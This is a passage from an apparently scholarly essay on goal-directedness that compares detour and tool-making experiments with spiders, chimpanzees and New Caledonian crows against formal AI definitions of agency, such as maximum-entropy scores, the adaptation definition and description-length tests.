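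This design addresses several rival explanations. Trial and error can't explain what a spider does on its first trial, and the lures were removed, so the spider wasn't following the sight or smell of prey. Weak inhibition doesn't explain the behavior either, because the spiders didn't repeatedly try to leap straight at the lures. Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* forms a plan on the tower, using an internal representation of where the prey is, and then carries it out.

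The remaining alternative is a simple scanning rule. Some researchers think that jumping spiders find their detours step by step, guided largely by how they move their eyes. For example, a spider might look at the prey, follow the walkway back from it with its eyes for as long as the walkway is unbroken, and then head for the place where it meets the ground. The spider would need to remember only one spot on the platform, and would not need to have a map or compare whole routes.

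Such a rule may well be part of the explanation, but it would not show that the spider has no goal. The rule starts from the prey's position and selects the walkway that leads there, so if the prey is in the other box, the spider takes the other walkway. The flexibility answer requires this dependence on outcomes, and it doesn't matter much whether the mechanism behind it is complex or simple.

Another experiment suggests that the spider remembers more than the prey's location. *Portia* saw a number of prey, walked towards them by a detour, and lost sight of them near the end while it climbed a second tower with opaque walls. During the climb, the experimenters sometimes changed the number of prey. Spiders that had seen one prey item and now found two, or the reverse, were less likely to finish the journey than when the number stayed the same, even though up to 21 minutes had passed. A change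 from three to six made no difference. The results suggest that what the spiders expected to find affected whether they went on, but this isn't a devaluation test, because they were also less likely to finish when there was more to eat.

*Portia* can also drop a method that fails. Experimenters put spiders on a small island in a tray of water, which they could leave by leaping or swimming. The experimenters chose at random which method would work. If a spider used the right one, the experimenter made waves that carried it to the next piece of land. If it used the wrong one, the waves pushed it back. Spiders that succeeded usually used the same method for the next stretch of water, and those that failed usually switched. Seven related species took the same test. The five that hunt as *Portia* does, by trying out different signals on another spider's web until one works, solved the problem.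 The two not known to hunt this way showed no sign of solving it.

### Lists that get worse before they get better

If walking away from food in order to reach it is a sign of having a goal, some very simple programs might have goals too. In *Classical sorting algorithms as a model of morphogenesis* (2024), Zhang, Goldstein and Levin took three textbook methods for sorting a list of numbers and had each number carry out the method for itself. In the simplest, *bubble sort*, a number compares itself with a neighbour and swaps places if the two are in the wrong order. They then made some of the numbers faulty, so that they no longer started swaps, and tracked how well ordered the list was at each step.

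The lists sometimes became less orderly for a while before they were sorted. Zhang and colleagues call this *delayed gratification*, and for two of the three methods their measure of it rose as they added more faulty numbers. They interpret it as an ability to give up some progress temporarily to get round a defect. The code has no instructions for detecting defects or accepting setbacks, so they regard this as a minimal form of problem-solving that nobody programmed in.

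A small example suggests a more modest interpretation. If we score the list 2, 4, 1, 3 by how many neighbouring pairs are in the right order, it scores two, for 2–4 and 1–3. Bubble sort may swap the 4 and the 1, giving 2, 1, 4, 3, which scores only one. Two more swaps produce 1, 2, 3, 4, which scores three. The score falls before it rises, although no number is faulty and there is no barrier to get round. If we instead count all the pairs in the wrong order, the total falls by one with each swap, from three to zero. So whether the list ever moves away from its sorted order depends on how we measure the distance.

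The same is true of Köhler's dog, however. Her straight-line distance from the food grew, but the distance she still had to walk shrank the whole time. The relevant question for both the dog and the list, then, is whether a move depends on where it leads, not whether it goes away from the goal. Each number in the list swaps because its neighbour is larger, and it would make the same swap even if a faulty number further along made the swap pointless. A fault changes which swaps happen and in what order, which could be enough to change the size of the dips, but it doesn't change what a working number does in a given situation.

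Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that a single neuron doesn't look ahead either, and that we should judge the whole list. But the whole list fails the same test. If swaps began to have a different effect, the rules would stay the same and the list would end up in the wrong order. The program is designed to sort, but nothing in these results shows that sorting is also a goal of the list. James's criterion, applied to behaviour alone, would count the list as having a goal, because its end is fixed and its path varies. The criterion that an action must depend on its outcome excludes the list, but still includes the spider with a simple scanning rule.

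### What varies in a detour

The animals in these experiments did very little except walk or swim. When it had to choose, a rat had two open paths, *Portia* had two walkways, and a spider on the island could leap or swim. The experimenters varied where the animal started, where the barrier stood and where the food was, and therefore which route would work. This variation is state breadth, which is useful as evidence, but the sorting programs and the ball in a bowl also have plenty of it without having a goal of their own. A list of ten numbers has more than 3.6 million possible starting orders, and bubble sort with no faulty elements will sort every one of them.

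Having more possible actions doesn't reliably make an animal better at detours. In the task with four compartments, canaries did much worse than quails and young herring gulls. The researchers suggested that a canary in the wild would simply fly over an obstacle, so it seldom has to find a way round on foot. An extra way of moving can therefore leave an animal less prepared for detours when it can't move that way.

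## Crows and apes that make tools

An animal can go round a barrier using movements it already has, whereas making a tool gives it a new action. If a banana lies outside a cage, beyond a chimpanzee's reach, no choice of route will help. But if the chimpanzee breaks a branch off a tree and brings it back, it can reach farther through the bars than it could before.

Köhler saw tool-making as a longer kind of detour. In *The Mentality of Apes* he counted any preliminary work that turns an unsuitable object into a usable one as tool-making. He pointed out that such work, taken by itself, has nothing to do with the food. Biting the end of a board doesn't bring a banana closer, and makes sense only as part of the whole sequence. An observer can therefore check whether the animal changes this work when the later steps need something different.

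In one of Köhler's simpler tests, fruit lay out of reach beyond the bars and a small tree lay at the back of the room. Sultan looked at the fruit, turned round, snapped off a thin branch, ran back and pulled the fruit in. Grande, who was older and much stronger, only chewed the branches. Four months later, when she had become more used to sticks, she tugged at an iron bar on the door, flicked a strip of cloth at the fruit, and tried to push a stone through the bars before she broke off a branch. Köhler thought a branch on a tree is simply hard to see as a stick. The bar, the cloth and the stone had little in common except that she tried to use each of them to reach the fruit.

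### Sultan's two rods

Köhler later gave Sultan two hollow bamboo rods, one thin enough to fit inside the other, and put the fruit just beyond the reach of either. Sultan tried each rod in turn, forcing his shoulder through the bars. He dragged a box over, then pushed it away. Then he laid one rod on the ground and pushed it forward with the other until the first rod touched the fruit. This could never bring the fruit back, but Köhler called it a "good error" because it at least connected Sultan with the fruit. Köhler put a finger into the open end of one rod as a hint, which had no effect. After more than an hour, Köhler gave up, left Sultan the rods, and told a keeper to watch.

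The keeper reported that over the next five minutes Sultan sat on the box playing with the rods and happened to hold them in a straight line. He pushed the thin one a little way into the thick one, jumped up, ran to the bars, and began to draw in a banana. Köhler arrived in time to see the rods come apart and Sultan join them again at once. Sultan then pulled in all the fruit without stopping to eat any, followed by other things that lay out of reach.

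Sultan probably joined the sticks by accident, and Köhler accepted this because his chimpanzees were always poking straws into holes. Luck does not explain why Sultan then ran straight to the bars, though he had been half turned away from them. But the keeper's report is the only evidence for the run, and Sultan also pulled in things he couldn't eat, which suggests that he soon enjoyed the method for its own sake.

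Sultan's later behaviour is better evidence that he joined the rods in order to reach further. When the long pole got caught between the bars, he took it apart and finished with one rod. Once he picked up two tubes, moved to join them, stopped, turned the wide one round to look at its other end, and dropped both. Knots in the bamboo blocked the wide tube at both ends. When Köhler cut one knot away, Sultan immediately tried to join the tubes. If two tubes had merely triggered the act of joining, he should have tried it while the wide one was still blocked. Another time, given a board slightly too wide for the tube, he gnawed its end, tested it in the opening, and gnawed again.

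Köhler also tested whether Sultan could make a longer tool from three tubes. He supplied two wide tubes and a thin one that fitted into both, and moved the fruit beyond the reach of any two joined together. Sultan fished with two joined tubes, suddenly pulled them in, turned them round, fitted the third tube on the other end, and got the fruit. He did this in his first session with three tubes, but he was only one animal, and he had been joining two tubes for over a week. Chica completely failed to understand the double rod when Köhler tried to teach her, though she used it later.

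Other chimpanzees seemed to want a longer stick without knowing how to make one. Rana held two short sticks end to end in her hand, so they looked like one long pole, and tried to climb it. Chica, on her second day with sticks, pressed a short one flat against a longer one and kept reaching, although this made it no longer. Like the planner with an out-of-date map, they had a goal and were wrong about how to reach it.

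### A stick to fetch a stick

In further tests, the chimpanzee had a short stick inside its cage. The fruit lay outside, too far away for the short stick to reach, but a longer stick lay outside to one side, where the short stick could reach it. To get the fruit, the chimpanzee first had to rake in the longer stick, which it couldn't eat.

Three of six chimpanzees succeeded in their first test. Sultan scraped at the fruit with the short stick, tore at a projecting wire, looked around, and then went to fetch the long stick. Grande lost interest, came back, sat still for a minute, and then did the same. Nueva, who was ill and had little appetite, soon gave up. When Köhler added some especially good fruit, she returned, looked around and solved the problem. This is a rough counterpart to devaluation, because the fruit became more valuable while the route to it stayed the same. However, the new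 fruit may simply have caught her attention.

Chica's first test didn't count, because she could reach the long stick by hand. When Köhler moved it further away, she raked it in with the short one. Tschego tried to get the fruit with straw, a blanket and the short stick for more than an hour, but ignored the long stick. She failed again two years later. Rana reached for the long stick by hand but never used the short one to get it. When Köhler quietly moved the short stick right beside the long one, Rana picked it up and hurried back to the fruit with it.

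Rana had the same two sticks as Sultan and could rake with them, though clumsily. She evidently wanted the fruit and probably wanted the long stick too, so neither a missing action nor a missing goal explains her failure. Köhler thought Rana associated the short stick so closely with the fruit that she couldn't use it for anything else.

A young male, Koko, had similar trouble with a box. He needed to drag it under a stick hanging on a wall, and he set off straight towards the stick. But his path led past the fruit, and each time he got there he turned aside and used the box on the fruit instead. Once he climbed onto the box in front of the fruit, which put him further away from it. Like the dog at the fence, he did worse when the food was close. He solved the problem several days later, while Köhler was out of the room for about three minutes, and repeated the solution without hesitation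 when Köhler set up the problem again.

### Betty and the wire

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes a laboratory experiment in Oxford with two New Caledonian crows, Betty and a male. It tested whether they would choose a hooked wire over a straight one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

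The experimenters then offered the birds only a straight piece of garden wire, nine centimetres long. In seven trials a bird dropped the wire into the tube and couldn't get it back. In the other ten a bird got the food, nine times with wire that Betty had bent into a hook and once when the male used the wire straight. To bend the wire, Betty wedged one end in sticky tape or held it with her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. On average she began bending 35 seconds into the trial and was using the hook 6 seconds later.

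Betty had used ready-made hooks before but had never seen anyone bend one. Her only known experience with flexible material was an hour with some pipe cleaners a year earlier. Weir and colleagues concluded that she had modified a tool in a new way for a specific task, with no model to copy. They added that the behaviour probably came from her earlier experience with objects. Others were less cautious, and Betty became a textbook example of animal intelligence.

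Researchers already knew that wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from twigs, but not that the crows bend them. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) describes 18 wild-caught birds that made 85 hooked tools in field aviaries. Ten of the birds bent some or all of their tools. A crow carves the hook from the joint where a side branch meets the stem. Bending only curves the shaft, perhaps to bring the hook into the middle of the bird's view.

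The birds bent their tools in three ways. All ten held the stick underfoot and pulled or twisted it with the bill, 45 times in total. One also pushed its tools against hard surfaces, 8 times, and another wedged them upright in a hole and pulled the shaft sideways, 3 times. Betty used this last method with the sticky tape. The stems they use are springy, so a crow has to bend them well past the shape it wants. The same action would bend a wire sharply, because wire springs back much less. Betty had been caught in the wild as a young bird, so her hook could have come from a routine way of finishing tools that happened to work very well on metal.

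Rutz and colleagues claim only that Betty's success can be explained without any exceptional understanding, not that she understood nothing. They suggest that a simple control would have helped, in which she had no need to bend the wire. If she had bent it anyway, the bending would look like a routine that any flexible stick sets off, whereas if she had left it straight, the bending would seem to depend on what it achieved. Nobody ran this control with Betty, who died in 2005.

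Some evidence still suggests that the result mattered. In all but one case she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds, and bent it only after that had failed. In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools* (2006), Weir and Kacelnik report later giving her strips of aluminium. Some were already bent, and she had to straighten them before they would work. She made the right change on four of five such trials, whereas a habit of bending whatever she picked up would have made those strips worse. But these were only five trials with one bird. Film notes from the University of Oxford also show that on one of them she had already probed for the food seven times with the unaltered strip, so she may have kept changing it until something worked.

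The claim that Betty invented the hook in a flash of insight has therefore lost most of its support. Rutz and colleagues think that unpublished experiments with eight more captive crows did not restore that support. They now find wire-bending by rooks more convincing, because wild rooks are not known to use tools for feeding. Rooks might still bend twigs for their nests, however. The claim that Betty bent the wire to get the food has lost much less support, because an animal can use an inherited routine for a purpose.

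### What counts as a new means

A means is new to an animal if it depends on an effect the animal has not used for that purpose before, and the animal produces the effect because of what it makes possible. If the animal already produces the same effect and changes only the object or the place, it is performing a familiar action in a new setting.

By this definition, Sultan's first double rod was a new means, if the keeper's report is accurate. He had poked things into holes before, but not to make a stick longer. Making the three-part pole was a familiar action in a new place, since he already knew how to lengthen a stick this way. So was raking in a long stick with a short one, although using one familiar action to prepare for another may have been new. Betty's hook is hard to classify because nobody knows what she had done with twigs before she was caught. Wild crows bend a shaft to curve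 it, whereas she bent a wire to make the hook itself.

An action can have a goal even when the means are familiar. A person who fetches a ladder for the hundredth time still does it to reach the roof. New means are useful evidence of a goal because an animal can't be acting from habit when it does something for the first time. The main confounds in these experiments all weaken that evidence.

An action that looks new may be an inherited routine, as Betty's may have been. An animal that has already practiced the parts of an action may have only a short last step to discover. Grande had four months of such practice between failing with the tree and succeeding, and Köhler excluded any case in which a chimpanzee had broken a piece off a box in play and only later used it as a stick. An animal that gets feedback during the attempt can also try one change after another until it gets the food, without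 knowing in advance which will work.

If an animal can get feedback by trying out its tool, it is much harder to show that the animal has foresight, but not much harder to show that it has a goal. An animal that changes a tool when it fails, and stops changing it when it works, is responding to the outcome. To show foresight as well, an experimenter would have to find that the animal's first change, made before any probing, was usually the right one.

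Whether tool-making increases action breadth depends on how finely actions are divided. Sultan could already grip, push and pull, so making a tool added no new movements, but it let him fetch fruit from twice as far away. The difference comes from combining actions. Four basic actions can be arranged into 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 sequences of four steps, and ten into 10,000, though most of these sequences will be useless. An animal that can chain its actions therefore has many possible means even with a small action space, and language-model agents that write their own tools from a few basic commands are in a similar position. Rana already had the two actions she needed, so a larger set would not have helped her much.

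### Response breadth

The philosopher Kim Sterelny gives the best argument that breadth matters to the mind itself, not only as evidence of it. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) sets out the version in Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World*. The argument starts with very simple control systems. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head detect a puff of air, so one cue produces one response. A vervet monkey that sees an eagle may hide, get ready to fight, or just become more alert, depending on circumstances. Sterelny calls this *response breadth*.

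Sterelny combines it with *robust tracking*, the ability to recognise something by several cues. A reed warbler, for example, judges whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, colour and timing, and by whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal with both abilities has what Sterelny calls a *decoupled representation*, an internal state that tracks some fact but doesn't have the function of producing any particular behaviour. He thinks such states are the forerunners of beliefs.

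The argument for requiring several responses is that a state with only one is ambiguous. The cockroach's internal state could mean "something is about to strike" or simply "run", since its behaviour fits both. The monkey's state can't just mean "hide", because the monkey sometimes doesn't hide. The same reasoning seems to apply to goals. If an animal's motivation only ever makes it pull, then "pull" describes that motivation as well as "get the fruit" does. Sultan's motivation led him to reach through the bars, tear at a wire, break off a branch and join two rods, the kind of variety Bennett's unity condition requires.

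Sterelny did not extend the account from beliefs to goals. *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays* (Sterelny 2001) argued that an animal could have belief-like representations of the world and still run on a simple hierarchy of drives, so the evolution of preferences needs its own explanation. Checking several cues is worthwhile for an animal because other animals may try to deceive it. But it can usually trust its hunger, since its organs do not benefit from misleading it, and a fixed ranking of drives will often be good enough.

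Spurrett replies that an honest signal can still be ambiguous, as when an artificial sweetener triggers sugar receptors. A clear signal may also leave the animal with a choice. Even if a cold animal knows exactly how cold it is, it still has to choose between shivering, huddling with others and moving somewhere warmer. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he argues that evolution tends to favour preferences, meaning internal rankings of options by expected value, in animals that can do many things with varying benefits and drawbacks. This connects goals with having many possible actions by explaining when it is useful to weigh outcomes, but an animal with few options could still weigh them.

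A rat with one lever is an obvious test of whether having a goal requires many possible actions. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, describes a version of contingency degradation, by Dickinson, in which a brief flash came before each free delivery of food. The rats learned to press the lever, apparently attributing the free food to the flash and the rest to the lever. Sterelny denied that even this was decoupled representation, because the rats had only been shown to use what they knew to press the lever. Papineau agrees, and suggests that the rat's knowledge of the lever may be no more than a tendency to press it when hungry.

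That may be right about what the rat knows, but it doesn't show that the rat lacks a goal. The argument from ambiguity works only if a second response is needed to separate "press" from "get food", and the devaluation experiments separated them with a single response.

Papineau instead counts a representation as decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when the animal wants different things. He imagines a rat that, on hearing a bell, presses a lever if it is hungry and pulls a chain if it is thirsty. A rat with only a lever can meet a minimal version of this criterion by pressing only when it wants the food.

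Counting responses can also be too permissive a test. Papineau points out that an animal could learn by pure habit to do one thing at a nearby fruit tree and another at a distant one. It would have some response breadth, yet keep doing both after the fruit had lost its value. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues more broadly that decoupled representation, as Sterelny defines it, occurs in almost every multicellular animal and doesn't capture what is special about beliefs. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against Christensen.

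Sultan and the rat do differ in response breadth. Sultan could use what he knew about sticks to get fruit or another stick, whereas Dickinson's experiment doesn't show that the rat could use what it knew about the lever for anything except pressing it. This gives Sultan more ways to reach a goal and makes it easier for an observer to work out which goal he has.

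## A simulated mouse, a thermostat and the formal definitions

Sultan and the rat differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show the effect of extra actions alone. But a programmer can give a simulated mouse two moves or 35 and keep everything else the same. Computer scientists use such mice to work out exact definitions of having a goal, and those definitions differ on whether the number of moves matters.

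### Predicting the mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, begin with a mouse that is equally likely to have cheese on its left or its right. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on and moves towards it or away from it. Following Dennett, they hold that we may say a thing has a goal when that helps us predict what it does. So they ask how much better an observer can predict the mouse by assuming it wants cheese than by assuming it moves at random.

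"It wants cheese" doesn't yet predict anything definite, because a mouse can want cheese and be bad at getting it. The measure therefore considers a whole range of imaginary mice, one for each possible rate of success. Each is as random as it can be while still succeeding at that rate. The observer then predicts with whichever imaginary mouse fits the real one best. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so MacDermott and colleagues call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For one choice among *k* moves, it is

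score = average of ln P(move, if it wants cheese) − ln(1/*k*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is over the moves the real mouse makes. The score is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. If the mouse makes several choices in a row, their scores add up.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting imaginary mouse does the same, so it makes the correct move with probability 0.8 and the mistake with probability 0.2. The average logarithm of these probabilities is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln(1/2), or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

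A mouse that always goes left scores zero, since it finds the cheese only half the time. Anything with just one possible move also scores zero, because ln 1 is zero, which fits the point that flexibility requires at least two options. Oddly, a mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because its behaviour depends on the cheese just as predictably. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark such cases.

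### More moves, higher scores

MacDermott and colleagues don't work through a single choice among more than two moves, but their formula covers it. The figures below extend their example and are not results from their paper. Suppose only one of *k* moves leads to the cheese, and the mouse still picks it 80 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the rest. Its score is then ln *k* − 0.50 − 0.2 × ln(*k* − 1).

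| Moves (*k*) | Success by pure chance | Score at 80% success | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| 35 | 3% | 2.35 | 3.56 |

A mouse with 35 moves, about as many as a chess player has in a typical position, finds the cheese no more often than a mouse with two, yet it scores about twelve times as much. Dividing each score by the highest possible score still leaves the two-move mouse at 28 per cent and the 35-move mouse at 66 per cent. A 35-move mouse that found the cheese on only 38 per cent of its attempts would still match a two-move mouse that never missed.

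MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how strongly the evidence from the mouse's behaviour favours a goal over pure chance, and that a larger decision problem gives an observer more opportunity to see such evidence. An 80 per cent success rate over a few trials could easily be luck if chance alone gives 50 per cent, but not if it gives 3 per cent.

Their definition suggests that more evidence for a goal also means more goal-directedness, because it counts a thing as goal-directed *to the extent that* the goal predicts its behaviour. A strict follower of Dennett could accept this and say that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

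However, the score can also rise when the mouse's goal stays the same. The maximum score for six successive choices between two moves is 4.16 nats, compared with 3.56 for a single choice among 35, but taking six steps instead of one doesn't make the mouse want cheese more. The score also depends on how the observer counts. If the observer of the 35-move mouse records only "right move" or "wrong move", the score for the same behaviour falls from 2.35 to 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that coarse and fine descriptions can give different results.

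One of their experiments supports the same conclusion. In a simulated four-by-ten grid, an agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto the cliff between them, while gusts of wind push it upwards. With one goal square, the best possible agent scored 37.8. When they extended the goal over more squares, its score fell to 21.4 for two squares and 16.8 for three, and was 18.9 for four. They explain that more ways of behaving succeed when the target is larger, so success is weaker evidence of trying. That seems right, but someone who would take any of three seats on a train is trying to sit down just as much as someone who wants one particular seat.

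In discussing the measure's limits, MacDermott and colleagues themselves recommend reading the score as evidence, and add that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. On this reading, having many moves makes a goal easier to detect without making it more of a goal. A high score among 35 moves may also reflect skill, since finding the one right move takes better information than choosing between left and right. (*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow.)

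### Cheese that never moves

The score covers only the circumstances that the mouse meets. If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that goes right out of habit scores the full 0.69. In an unchanged maze, the walker with the stored list would also score the same as the planner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the circumstances might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit. Moving the cheese rules out the habitual mouse, however many actions the mouse can choose from.

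Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise other problem cases. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so no move is better than any other and every possible behaviour scores zero. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. They object that random wandering then looks the same as the best possible pursuit of the goal. This is a serious problem if a score of zero means that the mouse has no goal, because a hungry mouse may well search an empty grid, but not if zero means only that we can't tell from the mouse's behaviour in that grid whether it has one.

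Their objection about *granularity* is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want this piece, or any piece, or just to stop being hungry. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by getting it the cheese, then its score for wanting cheese is at least as high as its score for wanting to be full. So a high score for cheese doesn't show that cheese is the mouse's ultimate goal.

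Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this and other problems that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The granularity problem doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An experimenter can feed the mouse something else first and see whether it still goes for the cheese, which is how psychologists distinguished the goal "press" from the goal "get food" in rats. No series of tests will rule out every other candidate goal, but most hypotheses have the same limitation.

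### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This definition doesn't require a score. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

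If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese by walking to it or by slipping into it, with a total probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability of getting the cheese is 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should go right.

If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that three times out of four the mouse goes the opposite way to the one it chose, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.30 and choosing left with probability 0.70. A mouse that wants cheese should then set off away from where the cheese probably is, as *Portia* does on its tower. If the experimenters keep the ice slippery but usually put the cheese on the left, the mouse should choose right again. A mouse that chooses right out of habit does well in the first and third arrangements but badly in the second, so two possible moves are enough to tell the two kinds of mouse apart.

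The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues imagine running the same arrangement over and over, with any change to the ice applying to every run, so the mouse can learn about it. If the ice changes just once, after the mouse has finished learning, we can't infer from its failure to adapt whether it has a goal. This condition is easy to state for a simulated mouse but hard to check in a real one, which may fail to adapt because it has no goal or because it hasn't noticed the change.

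A further test separates means from ends. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that getting cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Contingency degradation relies on the same idea, and a rat that responds to it meets the adaptation definition even with only one lever.

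### The rock, the thermostat and their makers

A rock of exactly the right size can perfectly block a pipe for someone who wants to reduce the flow of water. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent.

They treat an ordinary thermostat the same way. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees, and someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. When the room is at 18 degrees, the thermostat switches the unit on. The room cools to 17 degrees, still below 20, so the unit stays on. The thermostat keeps responding as it did with the heater, which now prevents the room from reaching 20 degrees.

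However, if the designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have built the thermostat to switch on when the room was too warm. Taken together, the thermostat and its designers do adapt, as do a frozen policy and the training process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and they recommend including that process when looking for goal-directed behaviour.

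Their example of a content-recommendation system shows why this can matter. Other researchers had suggested training such a system on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. But developers usually build that model from the past behaviour of real users. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the model would change, and so would the recommendations that training produced. The whole process therefore adapts to how it influences people. Someone who examined only the finished program could miss this, because the program stays the same from one day to the next.

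Including the maker in the analysis is a good way to predict what the next version of a system will do, but it doesn't show that the system has a goal of its own. If a plumber chooses a rock to fit a pipe, the plumber and the rock together adapt to the pipe's width, but the goal is clearly the plumber's. Similarly, an ordinary thermostat has a design objective, but the goal belonged to its designers.

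This would change if the thermostat also recorded whether the room gets warmer when the unit is on, and reversed its rule if the room gets colder. If someone swapped the heater for a cooler, the improved thermostat would make a mistake for a while and then correct it without help from its designers. It would still have only two actions, on and off. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on the one by Kenton and colleagues, contrasts a thermostat that follows fixed temperature thresholds with a self-driving car that models how steering and braking affect its position and speed. The car has both a better model and many more possible actions, whereas the two thermostats differ only in whether they respond to what their actions do, which is the difference that matters under the adaptation definition.

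A critic could fairly say that the improved thermostat has only gained one more rule, like the table with an entry for each position of the wall. A thermostat that copes with one kind of change gives much weaker evidence of a goal than one that also copes with an open window, a broken switch or a heater that takes an hour to warm up. But these are all changes in circumstances, and the thermostat could handle many of them just by switching the heater on and off at different times.

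Dennett wanted more breadth for a different reason. An ordinary thermostat would work as before if it were moved from a boiler to a refrigerator, so nothing inside it makes its goal specifically about rooms. With more kinds of input and output, it would fit fewer jobs, and its states would have more specific meanings. This is a good argument for more kinds of input. If someone holds a candle next to the sensor, the thermostat will leave the heating off in a freezing room, which suggests that it controls its sensor's temperature rather than the room's. A second sensor across the room would help correct this, but a third action besides switching on and off would not.

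### Choosing what to measure

These verdicts depend on where an observer draws the line around a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every element of agency depends on an observer's choices about what belongs to the agent, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They point out that an observer could describe even a broken thermostat that always gives 20 degrees as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20. A fixed policy seems to adapt if any change in its output counts, but not if the observer requires the policy itself to change.

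The planner in the maze works out different moves when its map is updated, although its program never changes. In one sense, then, its policy is as fixed as the stored list. But if adapting means acting differently in response to new information about where actions lead, only the planner adapts.

MacDermott and colleagues make a related criticism of *Discovering Agents*. Its method relies on the modeller to mark some features of the world as *mechanisms*, such as how slippery the ice is. If the modeller represents the same mouse without marking any mechanisms, the method finds no agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which features the model includes.

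Calling the necessary choices arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues do, makes the situation sound worse than it is. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once a passenger chooses the train or the ground as the frame, their speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once an experimenter specifies that the system is the thermostat without its designers, and that the heater now cools, there is a fact about whether the thermostat will change what it does. In *True Believers*, Dennett described two simple views of belief, one on which having a belief is an objective internal fact, like having a virus, and another on which it is a matter of interpretation, like having style. He added that no serious theorist holds either view in so simple a form, and goals seem to need a similar middle position.

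### Short descriptions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn Dennett's idea into a comparison between two kinds of description. They treat a system as a *device* if a rule connecting its inputs to its outputs best explains its behaviour, and as an *agent* if a goal does. They start with even odds and use Bayes' rule to update them as they watch the system behave.

In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle follows a fixed rule and responds only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such rules. Described as an agent, it heads for one of the balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent rose to more than 900 to one. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds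 strongly favoured a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent.

A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device, although one might say it was trying to avoid them. A simple rule, to turn right when facing a wall, explains its path well. But the only possible goals in the experiment were four balloons, so it never tested "avoid walls" as a goal.

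As Kenton and colleagues object, such a test has nothing to compress when a system makes only a single choice between left and right. But when a system has four possible moves at each of 25 steps, a full record of its behaviour takes 50 bits, while naming one of four balloons takes two, plus extra bits for any mistakes. A system with only two moves needs 50 steps to produce a record that long. An observer therefore has to watch for longer when a system has fewer actions, and the approach fails completely only when there is very little behaviour to watch.

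Orseau and colleagues describe the thermostat as "on the knife edge". The rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has an advantage. The unity condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a firmer answer. One simple mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does, so attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the explanation.

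The two approaches disagree most clearly about frozen policies. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues note that a mechanical description of this network would mostly be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. By their test, the network is a strong candidate for a description in terms of a goal. By the adaptation definition, it generally isn't an agent without its training process. If someone reversed the rule for deciding who wins, the frozen network would presumably keep choosing the moves that used to win, so "it wants to win" would no longer predict its moves well.

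This shows the other weakness that Kenton and colleagues see in the compression approach. Because the approach looks only at what a system actually does, it may wrongly classify a system as an agent when its behaviour is the best one by accident, as with the rock in the pipe. Adding more possible moves wouldn't solve this.

### Many starting points, one end

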